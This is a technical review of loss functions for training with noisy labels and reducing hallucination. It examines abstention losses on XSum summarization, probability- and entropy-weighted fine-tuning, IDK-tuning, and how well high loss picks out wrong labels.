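The paper gives two entity hallucination rates for ordinary training, 17.2% in the table and 15.5% in the text. With the lower figure, the abstention loss alone would reduce the rate by 2.0 points instead of 3.7, and sentence truncation at δ = 0.7 would not reduce it. The higher figure is probably right. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021), which introduced EntFA, reports that 82.8% of ordinary BART's entities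 are factual, which leaves 17.2%.

The earlier paper's scores for ordinary training and for sentence truncation at δ = 0.7 exactly match the later paper's on every measure in the table that both papers report. However, the earlier paper describes them as results on the official test set of 11,334 articles, while the later paper describes them as results on 3,000 articles. Some rows of the table may therefore come from different articles. Each row also gives a single score, with no measure of how much results vary between training runs.

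The automatic judges are fairly weak. When EntFA sorted entities into supported, unsupported but true, and untrue, it found 56% of the untrue ones, and 71% of those it labeled untrue were. In their 2021 paper, Cao and colleagues also compare several scores with human ratings of factuality for XSum summaries. The correlation was 0.18 for EntFA, 0.04 for an older version of DAE, and 0.16 for ROUGE-1, which isn't meant to measure factuality.

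### Is it an advantage to keep every reference?

The truncation results seem to support keeping all the data, since the ROUGE-1 of sentence truncation falls from 44.1 to 42.7 as δ rises from 0.3 to 0.7. But truncation can remove any text, while the abstention loss applies only to entities, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discarding. A better test, which Cao and colleagues did not run, would be to skip entity tokens with a high loss and train normally on everything else. Like abstention, that would keep the usable words around an invented figure. It might work about as well, since with α = 1 the abstention loss already removes almost four fifths of the gradient from an entity with probability 0.01.

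Discarding a lot of data can also do surprisingly little harm. Flores and Cohan deleted every XSum reference that contained an unsupported name, number or date, which left 110,745 of 204,045 training examples. A version of ROUGE based on longer matches fell only from 35.2 to 34.8, and the share of summaries with an unsupported detail fell from 76.9% to 69.3%. Their model had already trained on the full dataset, so ROUGE might fall further for a model that had not.

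Results are similar for newer language models. Huang and colleagues discarded 40% to 58% of their 10,000 short question-answer pairs, depending on the model, to keep only facts that the model had already learned. Even so, discarding roughly matched SEAL without beam search.

Discarding whole examples doesn't clearly reduce general ability either. Xu and colleagues averaged scores on four tests, covering knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions. The method that discards unfamiliar examples scored 74.1 against SEAL's 76.1 on Qwen3 4B, 77.8 against 77.2 on Qwen3 8B, and 49.1 against 47.0 on Llama 3.1 8B. If discarding removed much useful training material, SEAL should have scored higher on all three models, but it did so only on Qwen3 4B.

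A better argument for keeping unsupported references is that they can still teach a model true facts. For example, one XSum article mentions only "Mr Juncker", but BART's summary calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. To find out where such knowledge comes from, Cao and colleagues in 2021 trained one model on XSum and another on CNN/DailyMail to fill in missing entities. Many of the true but unsupported entities had a high probability only under the XSum model, so BART had probably learned them from XSum's training data. Deleting every reference with an unsupported detail would remove these facts too.

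### Does the model abstain on the right entities?

To test this, Cao and colleagues used 240 summaries generated by ordinary BART. Annotators had checked every entity in them against the article and outside sources. For each entity, Cao and colleagues gave the abstention-trained model the article and the part of the summary before the entity, then looked at how it continued. In this test, the model could output the abstention token.

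| What the model does next | 583 supported entities | 118 true but unsupported entities | 134 false entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the same entity | 81.8% | 64.4% | 17.2% |
| Abstains | 13.0% | 25.4% | 77.6% |
| Continues without an entity | 5.1% | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| Writes a different entity | 0.2% | 2.5% | 0.7% |

The model abstains on 77.6% of the false entities and only about 15% of the 701 true ones, so it has learned something about where BART makes errors. But because true entities are much more common, its 210 abstentions are split almost evenly, with 104 on false entities and 106 on true ones.

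A higher penalty for abstaining makes the warnings more reliable. With α = 2, the model abstains on 68.7% of the false entities (92) and 6.8% of the true ones (48), so about a third of the warnings are false alarms.

We can also use these counts to compare abstention with simpler ways of detecting false entities, which Cao and colleagues tested on the same dataset in 2021. The F1 score below combines the share of false entities that a method finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. The table averages this score with the matching score for true entities, so a method cannot do well just by calling every entity true.

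| Method | Accuracy | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Call every entity true | 84.0% | 45.6 |
| Call an entity false if it is not in the article | 81.3% | 74.2 |
| Abstention, α = 1 | 83.7% | 75.1 |
| Abstention, α = 2 | 89.2% | 80.4 |
| EntFA | 91.0% | 81.8 |

At α = 1, the setting used for all the summary scores, the abstention class is hardly better than checking whether the entity appears in the article. At α = 2 it nearly matches EntFA, which is impressive because EntFA learned from human labels and the abstention class learned only from the noisy references. The abstention class also has a harder task, because it must judge the position before the model has written the entity. Cao and colleagues give no summary scores for α = 2, so we don't know whether these more accurate warnings would lead to better summaries.

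The model repeats 64.4% of the true but unsupported entities, as one would expect when the loss depends on how predictable a label is. If the model can predict "Jean-Claude" from "Juncker", the loss is low and there is no reason to abstain, whether or not the article contains the name. Such additions may suit a newspaper reader, but not someone who needs a summary to contain only what the document states.

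### How much depends on the search?

The abstention-trained model writes more factual summaries than ordinary BART only when it uses beam search. Cao and colleagues varied the beam size from 1 to 32. At size 1, which is greedy decoding, the model with its decoding penalty had almost the same error rate as BART. Its error rate fell rapidly as the beam grew, while BART's fell only slightly.

The penalty doesn't help greedy decoding, so this result shows the effect of the training alone, which is very small. With a beam size of six, however, the abstention loss without the penalty raised DAE from 34.6 to 39.1, so even that gain seems to depend on the search.

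A likely reason is that weaker training on doubtful entities leaves the model less confident about them. Suppose ordinary BART gives its most probable sum of money a probability of 0.4, and the abstention-trained model gives it 0.1. Writing the sum then lowers the text's log probability by 0.9 nats with ordinary BART and by 2.3 with the abstention-trained model. Greedy decoding writes the sum with either model. But suppose a sentence without any sum lowers the log probability by 1.5 nats at the same point, and the two texts are otherwise equally probable. Beam search then chooses the text with the sum for ordinary BART and the text without it for the abstention-trained model.

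The comparison with truncation is a little unfair because only the abstention model gets a decoding penalty. The XSum comparison also leaves out the rejection sampling that Kang and Hashimoto used alongside truncation.

An ordinary model might even be able to use a similar penalty without an abstention class. The best abstention probability is 1 − α/H, where H is the entropy of the next token, so the penalty log(1/(1 − r)) becomes

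log(H/α) if H > α, and 0 otherwise

With α = 1 and twenty equally likely sums of money, H is 3.0 nats and the penalty is 1.1. One could compute H at every position with any language model and apply the penalty only where an entity follows. Ordinary BART gives many hallucinated entities a low probability, which can serve as a warning. EntFA started from this observation. Comparing the two penalties would show whether training with an abstention class adds anything, but Cao and colleagues did not compare them.

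The form of the penalty seems to matter less. Penalising only the most doubtful token instead of the average, with a weight of λ = 10, gave 30.0 on FactCC, 41.7 on DAE and 42.7 on ROUGE-1. The average penalty gave nearly the same scores at λ = 3.

### Safer or just vaguer?

ROUGE-1 falls from 45.1 to 41.4 as λ rises from 0 to 5. The summaries stay at about eighteen words, so length is not the cause. Cao and colleagues attribute the fall to more abstract wording and point out that ordinary training can gain ROUGE by inventing details in the style of the references. However, a summary can also lose ROUGE by leaving out information, and none of the factuality measures penalises that.

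One example article is about a hospital joining a register for a dangerous condition in twin pregnancies. Ordinary BART places the hospital in Swansea and the model trained with sentence truncation places it in Worcestershire, although the article mentions neither. The abstention-trained model's output names no place and describes the condition as a rare blood disorder that babies are born with. This avoids an invented location but omits any mention of twins, and the description isn't quite accurate, since the condition arises in the womb when twins share a placenta.

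Another article reports that a woman accused of murdering a child received bail on condition that she stay in a hospital. Both ordinary BART and the truncated model add that the child was her two-year-old daughter and name the hospital. The abstention-trained model omits these details, but its summary contradicts itself by saying that the woman was remanded in custody after a judge granted her bail. Its loss treats only entities as doubtful, so it doesn't protect against this kind of error.

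### What human readers preferred

Cao and colleagues also asked people to compare summaries of 150 articles, shown in random order, and choose the more faithful one. They used λ = 2 for the abstention model and left out pairs of summaries that shared more than 70% of their words.

| Abstention compared with | More faithful | Less faithful | Both factual | Both non-factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.3% | 23.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
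| Token truncation, δ = 0.5 | 32.0% | 26.0% | 22.7% | 19.3% |

The percentages all match whole numbers of articles out of 150, which suggests one verdict per article. Readers preferred abstention to ordinary training in 59 comparisons and ordinary training in 35. If they had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. They preferred abstention to truncation in 48 comparisons and truncation in 39, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 39% of the time. The human comparison is good evidence that abstention improves on ordinary training, but it doesn't show that abstention is better than truncation.

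The verdicts were also rather noisy. Three annotators judged a shared set of 50 examples, and their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When both summaries were flawed, some annotators marked them as equally bad, while others chose the one with fewer errors. On examples where all three picked a winner, agreement was 0.62. Random disagreement tends to hide a real preference, so abstention's advantage might be larger than the 48 to 39 split. A test with several hundred articles and more than one verdict on each could settle this.

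Abstention with its decoding penalty did not clearly beat token truncation at δ = 0.5 in human evaluation. The choice of baseline makes this result harder to interpret, because token truncation at this setting scored lower on FactCC and DAE than sentence truncation at δ = 0.7, and its entity hallucination rate was slightly worse than that of ordinary training.

### Newer models

No independent group seems to have repeated the XSum comparison with BART or a newer summariser, so the results come from one dataset and one model from 2020. XSum is also unusually noisy, so there may be less to gain on cleaner data.

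Huang and colleagues ran the closest test on newer models, although SEAL has a different loss and the task is answering questions from memory. They used short questions, biographies and LongFact, whose prompts require long answers about specific objects. Answers to LongFact prompts score higher for containing many facts as well as for getting them right.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Discarding | SEAL, no beam search | SEAL, penalised beam search |
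|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 64.5 | 63.1 | 65.4 | 67.2 |
| Mistral, 7B | 53.6 | 56.3 | 55.2 | 58.3 |
| Mistral Nemo, 12B | 59.5 | 62.0 | 62.3 | 64.8 |

Abstaining clearly beats discarding only with the penalised search, as on XSum and in SEAL's other tests. The models trained by discarding again used greedy decoding.

The penalty does not seem to work by making answers vaguer, at least on these tasks. With the penalised search, SEAL's biographies contained on average 17.7 correct claims for Llama 3, 13.5 for Mistral and 18.4 for Mistral Nemo, compared with 17.2, 10.6 and 14.9 after discarding.

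## What else can a loss do with a doubtful token?

When the model finds a token implausible, an abstention loss reduces that token's influence on training and raises an abstention probability, which the model can still compute when it generates text. Several other losses reduce the influence of doubtful tokens, often much more strongly, without an extra output.

At the best r, the abstention loss multiplies the gradient of the log loss by α/ℓ. The table gives this multiplier for other losses.

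| Loss | Label at 0.9 | Label at 0.5 | Label at 0.1 | Label at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Abstention loss, α = 1, best r | 1 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, exponent 0.7 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Log loss times the label's own probability | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Truncation below 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Of the alternatives, the abstention loss reduces the influence of implausible labels the least. In the earlier batch of ten photographs, the wrong label still outweighed the nine correct ones under the abstention loss with α = 1. Generalised cross-entropy cuts the wrong label's influence to 0.04 and probability weighting cuts it to 0.01, both below the correct labels' combined 0.09. But probability weighting also halves the influence of a label the model gives probability 0.5, which the abstention loss leaves unchanged. Stronger protection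 against wrong labels can therefore slow the learning of correct ones too.

### Generalised cross-entropy

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed the loss

L = (1 − p^q)/q

Its gradient is p^q times the gradient of the log loss. As q approaches zero, the loss becomes the log loss. At q = 1 it is 1 − p, which is half the mean absolute error between the prediction and the label.

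The loss 1 − p resists random label noise because it is symmetric: with ten classes, its values for the ten possible labels always add up to nine. Suppose 40% of labels are wrong, spread evenly over the other nine classes, and p is the probability of the true class. The average loss on a photograph is then

0.6·(1 − p) + (0.4/9)·(9 − (1 − p)) = 0.56·(1 − p) + 0.4

The noise shrinks the loss and adds a constant, but the minimum stays at p = 1. Under the log loss, it would move to p = 0.6.

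However, training with 1 − p is very slow. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and Sabuncu found that it reached at most 38.3% test accuracy in 2,000 epochs, whereas the log loss reached 39.9% in seven. An untrained network gives each of the 100 classes a probability of about 0.01, so each label's gradient starts at about a hundredth of its size under the log loss.

An exponent q between zero and one is a compromise between cross-entropy and 1 − p. With q = 0.7 and ten classes, the losses for the ten labels add up to between 11.4 and 12.9, so the loss is nearly symmetric, and a label with probability 0.01 still gets four times the gradient it would get under 1 − p. Zhang and Sabuncu also tried a truncated version that is flat for labels with probability below 0.5. Almost every label is below that level early in training, so their method alternates between updating the network and choosing again which examples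 to leave out.

### Weighting a token by its own probability

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) multiplies each token's log loss by p, the model's current probability for that token, and treats p as a constant when computing the gradient. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) derives this loss from reinforcement learning. Ordinary fine-tuning on a reference answer has the same gradient as sampling answers from the model and rewarding only those that match the reference, with a reward of 1/p. This reward is 2 for a token with probability 0.5 and 100 for one with probability 0.01, and multiplying by p makes it 1 for every reference token.

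The resulting gradient is the same as that of 1 − p, the loss that trained too slowly on CIFAR-100. This loss can work in fine-tuning because a pretrained model already gives most tokens a reasonable probability. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation on three kinds of data. Before fine-tuning, the average probability of a training token was about 0.8 for mathematics, 0.5 for medical reasoning, and 0.01 for puzzles built from large letters drawn with keyboard characters. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for mathematics and medical reasoning, and exact matches for the puzzles.

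| Data | Model | Before | Log loss | 1 − p | Log loss, skipping tokens below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 | 38.2 |
| Medicine | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 | – |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 27.6 | 33.6 | 33.8 | – |
| Puzzles | Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1.3 | 0 | – |
| Puzzles | Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 35.2 | 0 | – |

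Weighting helps a lot in mathematics, makes little difference in medicine and prevents the models from learning the puzzles at all. Skipping tokens with a probability below 0.2 did about as well as weighting on the four models trained on mathematics, slightly worse on three and better on one. When Li, Qiu and colleagues trained on only the most probable 10% of tokens, the results were better still. So a smooth weight seems to offer little over a cut-off when the model already knows the subject.

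Wu, Zhou and colleagues report similar gains in mathematics and some gains in programming. On HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 62.2% before fine-tuning, 54.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 67.7% with DFT. But on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. A fact the model doesn't know starts with a low probability, so DFT gives it little weight.

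The tokens to which DFT gives little weight are often harmless. After training, the tokens with the lowest probabilities were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let". Much of the gain in mathematics may therefore come from letting the model keep its own phrasing, as with masking high-perplexity tokens, rather than from avoiding errors.

### Entropy and anchors

DFT gives "Lyon" and "kettle" in the earlier examples the same weight, 0.02. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* instead multiplies the log loss by the entropy of the model's 20 most probable tokens, divided by log 20 so that the weight lies between zero and one. If the 20 probabilities are first rescaled to sum to one, "Lyon" gets a weight of about 0.03 and "kettle" gets 1. This is nearly the reverse of what the DAC loss does.

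The experiments trained three models, already tuned to follow instructions, on 19,000 mathematical solutions.

| Model | Tasks | Before | Log loss | DFT | Entropy weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Mathematics | 68.3 | 69.4 | 63.5 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | General | 81.1 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Mathematics | 43.8 | 66.5 | 55.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | General | 84.8 | 81.6 | 80.7 | 83.7 |
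| GLM4 9B | Mathematics | 34.5 | 40.1 | 36.4 | 39.4 |
| GLM4 9B | General | 76.6 | 70.6 | 68.2 | 72.7 |

Models trained with entropy weighting learned almost as much mathematics as those trained with the log loss, and forgot less of everything else. DFT did worse than the log loss on mathematics with all three models, although its best earlier results were in mathematics. The training data may explain this, because a much larger model wrote the solutions and the researchers kept only correct ones. Few of the improbable tokens can have been errors, and many were probably part of reasoning that the smaller models lacked.

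DFT can also become unstable. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), Zhu, Su and colleagues point out a feedback loop in which a token's weight rises with its probability, training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data, and the model drifts away from its starting point. To counter this, they add a penalty, with a weight of 0.05, on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model and the current one.

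Llama 2 7B scored 31.4% before training. After training on 10,000 medical questions, it scored 33.4% with the log loss, 29.2% with DFT and 42.0% with DFT plus the anchor. The anchor does not help by itself, since the log loss with the same kind of penalty scored only 31.0%. With 100,000 questions, DFT did better than the log loss (38.1% against 35.7%), and the anchored version scored 40.0%. DFT's trouble with factual knowledge may therefore depend on the amount of training data.

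The company Writer has already used the anchored loss commercially, to turn an open model with 744 billion parameters into an agent that plans and calls software tools (Du, Kamble and colleagues, 2026, *Palmyra x6 Technical Report*). Writer chose this loss because it had only a small set of training examples and didn't want to damage the model's existing abilities. The new model beat the company's previous one on all six benchmarks, but the two differ in far more than the loss, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the weighting.

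### Pushing doubtful tokens away

A loss can also give a token a negative weight, so that training makes it less probable. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting*, do this in three steps:

1. Score each token as Pang and colleagues do, by how much lower its loss is under a fine-tuned copy of the model.
2. Treat the 70% of tokens with the highest scores as positive and the rest as negative.
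3. Train the original model on the loss below, raising the weight w steadily from zero to about 0.25.

L = (average loss of positive tokens) − w·(average loss of negative tokens)

Relative to a positive token, each negative token has a weight larger in magnitude than w, because the negative group is smaller. At w = 0.25, that weight is −0.25 × 0.7/0.3 = −0.58.

The table compares this with ignoring the negative tokens. Each method uses the split that worked best for it, and ignoring worked best when only half of the tokens were kept. Scores are averaged over five benchmarks for the Llama models and four for Qwen.

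| Model | Before | All tokens | Ignoring | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.6 | 30.4 | 32.4 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37.4 | 46.9 | 48.8 | 52.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.7 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 59.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36.9 | 42.5 | 53.7 | 59.0 |

Forgetting doubtful tokens scored 2.5 to 5.3 points higher than ignoring them on every model. With the same 70% split for both methods, which is the fairest comparison, the 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 48.4 with ignoring and 52.2 with forgetting. On the 8-billion-parameter model, forgetting added about 10 points on multilingual questions and 6 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but nothing on mathematical word problems.

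Differences of about a point may mean little. A constant weight of 0.0001 should be almost the same as ignoring the tokens, yet it raised the 3-billion-parameter model's average from 48.4 to 49.6. A gap of nearly four points is harder to attribute to chance.

It is also unclear what the model forgets. About two thirds of the tokens had a lower loss under the copy, but splitting the tokens at that point gave worse results than choosing the proportion directly. The negative group presumably includes many ordinary words whose loss hardly changed. The effect on these words is small, because the downward pull on a token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's predicted probability. A word with a probability of 0.95 receives a twentieth of the full pull, while an implausible token receives nearly all of it.

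That pull doesn't weaken as the token becomes less probable, because the log loss has no upper limit. Training could therefore keep lowering the loss by making negative tokens even less probable, harming the model's other abilities. Here a small weight and a single pass through the data seem to have prevented this. The method also made the whole process take 26 to 32% longer, mostly because of the extra model and the scoring.

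### A target that asks for "I don't know"

None of these losses lets the model express doubt. IDK-tuning, the method in *I Don't Know*, adds an [IDK] token for this purpose and trains the model with a loss that SEAL later adopted. When the model's most probable token is wrong, the loss moves a share *a* of the training target, at most half, from the correct token to [IDK]. Suppose a text continues "Paris is the capital of" with "France", but the model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.6 and "France" 0.06. Then *a* is 0.5 × (1 − 0.06/0.6) = 0.45, so "France" keeps 0.55 of the target and [IDK] receives the rest.

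Under the DAC loss, by contrast, the only target is "France", and abstention rises only while doing so lowers the loss. The [IDK] token avoids the DAC's slow start because gradient descent raises its score in proportion to a − r, which is close to a when r is tiny.

Training with an explicit target can fail. Without the cap on a and the extra term that penalises [IDK] when the model is right, models learned to predict [IDK] almost everywhere. Even with both, training broke down for the two smallest models (70 million and 160 million parameters) because their initial probability for [IDK] was so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss enormous.

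Cohen, Dobler and colleagues, who developed the method, applied it to BERT (an older model that fills in missing words), Mistral 7B and a range of Pythia models. They trained Mistral on a billion tokens of general text from The Pile, a large public collection, without any question-answer labels, then tested it on facts phrased as unfinished sentences. Precision is the share of its answers that were correct, and recall is the share of all items it answered correctly. The two are equal for the original model, which always answers.

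| Test | Original accuracy | Precision after IDK-tuning | Recall after IDK-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA, Google-RE | 48.1 | 71.1 | 40.6 |
| LAMA, T-REx | 71.2 | 88.5 | 65.5 |
| LAMA, SQuAD | 45.8 | 72.0 | 44.3 |
| TriviaQA | 52.0 | 72.5 | 52.0 |
| PopQA | 35.5 | 78.1 | 20.5 |

*I Don't Know* describes the loss of recall as small, which is fair for TriviaQA and SQuAD, but on PopQA the model lost more than two fifths of its correct answers. Training on the same text with the ordinary log loss left accuracy almost unchanged, so the gain in precision does not come from extra knowledge. When the model could not output [IDK], its ROUGE scores for summaries fell by only 0.1 to 0.3 points on three datasets.

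### Does the learned signal beat the model's own probabilities?

Changing the loss weights affects only training, while an extra output also provides a signal that can be used later. That signal is useful only if it adds information to the model's ordinary predictions. In theory it may add none, because the best r under the DAC loss depends only on the entropy, which an ordinary model also provides.

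An ideal model would also use the [IDK] token much like a confidence threshold. Suppose the model's best answer is right with probability π and the remaining probability is spread thinly over many other answers. At the minimum of the loss, [IDK] gets more probability than the best answer when π falls below about 0.26.

*I Don't Know* compares the token with two methods that need no further training. The first accepts Mistral's answer only if the probability of the answer's first token is above a threshold chosen on separate data. The second, semantic entropy, samples several answers, groups them by meaning and refuses to answer unless more than half fall into one group. Each table cell gives precision, then recall.

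| Test | Confidence threshold | Semantic entropy | IDK-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA, Google-RE | 60.0 / 40.0 | 70.1 / 38.9 | 71.1 / 40.6 |
| LAMA, T-REx | 80.4 / 63.5 | 88.0 / 65.4 | 88.5 / 65.5 |
| LAMA, SQuAD | 64.4 / 33.5 | 70.2 / 44.5 | 72.0 / 44.3 |
| TriviaQA | 70.4 / 41.1 | 68.5 / 52.5 | 72.5 / 52.0 |
| PopQA | 64.6 / 20.6 | 68.7 / 20.4 | 78.1 / 20.5 |

PopQA gives the clearest comparison because all three methods have nearly the same recall. Each gets about 205 of 1,000 questions right, but the threshold also gives 113 wrong answers, semantic entropy 93 and IDK-tuning 57. IDK-tuning has a similar advantage over the threshold with BERT on Google-RE, where its precision is 78.1% against 58.8% at almost equal recall.

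The learned token beats the probability of the first token, at least at the one threshold tested. But the first token's probability is a crude measure for answers of several tokens, and a curve over many thresholds would be more convincing. IDK-tuning leads semantic entropy by at most two points on the three LAMA sets, where its main advantage is that it needs one answer per question instead of several.

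A follow-up by some of the same researchers suggests that the token mostly exposes information the model already has. In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) trained simple linear classifiers to predict from a model's internal state whether its next answer would be right. With the best layer for each of 16 datasets, the classifiers averaged 68.9% accuracy on the original Mistral and 67.3% on the IDK-tuned version. Tuning improved the predictions on seven datasets and worsened them on nine. The paper concludes that IDK-tuning helps a model capture uncertainty, but its table does not support this.

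No comparable test exists for the abstention class. The results for [IDK] may not apply to it, because [IDK] has an explicit target and was trained on a billion tokens of general text.

Where a model signals doubt may also matter. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) fine-tuned models to put an "I don't know" token before the answer, after it or in place of it. Placing it after the answer worked best overall. By then the model can use most of its own answer, whereas a model with an abstention class has to judge each position in advance.

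## Can the loss tell a wrong label from a hard one?

Abstaining and discarding both work only if wrong labels have a higher loss than correct ones. But a correct label can have a high loss because the example is difficult or rare, and a wrong label can have a low loss because the same mistake occurs throughout the data.

Cao and colleagues raise the first problem as a limitation of their method, since a good summary sometimes needs arithmetic. Suppose an article reports that a council employed 240 librarians and dismissed 90, and the reference says that 150 remain. A model that can't yet subtract reliably may give "150" a probability of 0.02. The loss is 3.9 nats, and with α = 1 the best abstention probability is 0.74, the same as for an invented figure with that probability. The model might therefore learn to abstain wherever a summary needs arithmetic, instead of learning to do the arithmetic.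 Cao and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

### Correct labels with a high loss

When the errors in an image dataset are known, researchers can count how often a high-loss image has a correct label. In *Late Stopping*, Yuan, Feng and Liu (2023) ranked 45,000 CIFAR training images, 40% of them mislabelled, once by loss and once by learning time. Learning time is the number of epochs before the network first predicts the given label several times in a row. Some of the label noise was random, and some was structured because it depended on what the image looked like.

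| Dataset | Noise | Wrong labels among the 5,000 images with the highest loss | Wrong labels among the 5,000 images learned last |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 91.5% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Image-dependent | 77.3% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Random | 84.7% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Image-dependent | 42.6% | 91.8% |

Picking images at random would give 40%, so the loss is almost useless in the last row. Deleting those 5,000 images would remove about 2,130 wrong labels and 2,870 correct ones. The loss might have separated the two groups better earlier in training, before the networks memorised many of the errors.

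*Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (Pan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) explains why structured label errors are harder to detect by their loss than random ones. Random errors pull the network in different directions, so it learns them slowly. If annotators regularly call trucks "automobiles", those errors reinforce one another, and their loss falls about as fast as that of difficult but correct examples. On CIFAR-100, a standard method that splits the examples into a low-loss and a high-loss group kept an average of only 69% of the correct labels across four kinds of noise.

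### What happens to rare groups

The correct examples that a filter removes tend to be from rare classes or unusual members of common ones, because a network learns common patterns first and the loss on these examples stays high for longer. In *Learning with Imbalanced Noisy Data by Preventing Bias in Sample Selection* (2024), accuracy fell sharply as the classes became more unequal in size and the labels noisier. Methods that select low-loss examples generally did worst, because they wrongly discarded examples of the rarest classes. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods on seven sets of medical images in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, and also named unequal class sizes as a persistent problem.

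Average accuracy can hide this kind of damage. *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training* (2021) tested a method that repeatedly trains on the examples with the lowest loss. The method improved accuracy on data with flipped labels, but it also widened the gaps between groups in error rates and in how often the model gave a favourable prediction.

Other remedies for label noise also work better for large groups than for small ones. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) turned some CIFAR-10 images upside down to create a minority of 30%, then tried three noise-resistant methods. The models' confidence stayed about as reliable as before for the majority until roughly a quarter of the labels were wrong, but its reliability for the minority was sensitive to errors even at low rates.

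*Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) gives a theoretical reason to be careful with rare examples. If an image appears l times among n training examples, memorising its wrong labels adds an error of at least the order of (l/n)² times the noise rate, so the harm is tiny when l is small. Two methods that correct the loss for label noise help on frequent images but have a real chance of doing worse than memorising the labels on rare ones. The theorem doesn't cover abstention.

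Giving hard examples more weight isn't a safe alternative. Some fairness methods retrain a classifier on the examples it got wrong, because many of them come from minority groups. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) shows that, as noise rises, mislabelled majority examples come to outnumber the minority examples in this set.

One partial remedy is to compare losses only among examples with the same given label. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* recommends this because losses under different labels may not be comparable. *Learning with Imbalanced Noisy Data by Preventing Bias in Sample Selection* reports that class-balanced selection worked better than the usual low-loss methods when some classes were much rarer than others. Selecting within each class keeps some examples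 of every class, but it can still discard an unusual group inside a large class.

The DAC should do less damage than deletion, because the label's score keeps rising while the model abstains. But none of these studies measured the DAC's effect on rare groups.

### Wrong labels with a low loss

The volunteer who sorts photographs of birds might file 80 of 100 marsh tits under "willow tit", since the two species look very similar. A network that has learned this pattern gives a marsh tit the label "willow tit" with probability 0.8, so the wrong label has a loss of 0.22 nats and the correct one 1.61. Discarding the fifth of these photographs with the highest loss removes all 20 correct labels and none of the wrong ones. The DAC with α = 1 avoids this harm but doesn't help, because the entropy of the labels is 0.50 nats, which is below α. The best abstention probability is therefore zero, and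 the model learns the error as it would under the log loss.

In *Subclass-Dominant Label Noise* (2023), Bai, Han and colleagues relabelled every CIFAR-10 photograph of an aeroplane on the ground as "automobile", which made only 2.7% of all labels wrong. The network learned these errors in the early epochs, when most methods assume that it is still learning correct patterns. Bai and colleagues suggest that the same could happen with Sphynx cats, which lack the whiskers that help people tell cats from dogs. If annotators label most of them as dogs, a network will learn to do the same.

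In a larger test with 20 classes, Bai and colleagues corrupted 20% of the labels. The network's best test accuracy was 85.2% with clean labels, 72.3% with random errors, and 68.5% with errors concentrated in particular subclasses.

The mislabelled images that a network learns early also do the most harm. In *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) divided 20,000 mislabelled CIFAR-10 images into five groups of 4,000 by how early a network had learned them. They added each group to the same 30,000 clean images and trained new networks on the resulting sets. Every set had the same share of wrong labels, but the earliest-learned group lowered test accuracy the most. A typical image in this group shows an aeroplane over the sea but is labelled "ship". In the network's internal features, 54% of the group's images lay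 closer to the centre of the wrong class than to the centre of their true class, compared with 5% of the other mislabelled images.

Reference texts also contain repeated errors. The Cochrane references include a phrase saying that the evidence is current to a certain date, even though the source gives no date. The date itself may have a high loss, but the words before it do not, because they are easy to predict. A model trained with an abstention loss could therefore still learn to add the phrase.

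### Facts that are new to the model

A label's loss also depends on whether the label agrees with what the language model learned in pretraining. In the earlier example of a newly elected president, suppose the model gives the old name a probability of 0.95 and the new one 0.01. An outdated reference with the old name has a loss of 0.05 nats and keeps its full weight. A correct reference with the new name has a loss of 4.6 nats and, with α = 1 and the best r, keeps only 22% of its weight.

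Yang and colleagues treat low probability as a sign that a token contains knowledge the model hasn't yet learned, so their filter masks predictable tokens. The designers of abstention losses interpret low probability in the opposite way, and neither interpretation can be right for every token.

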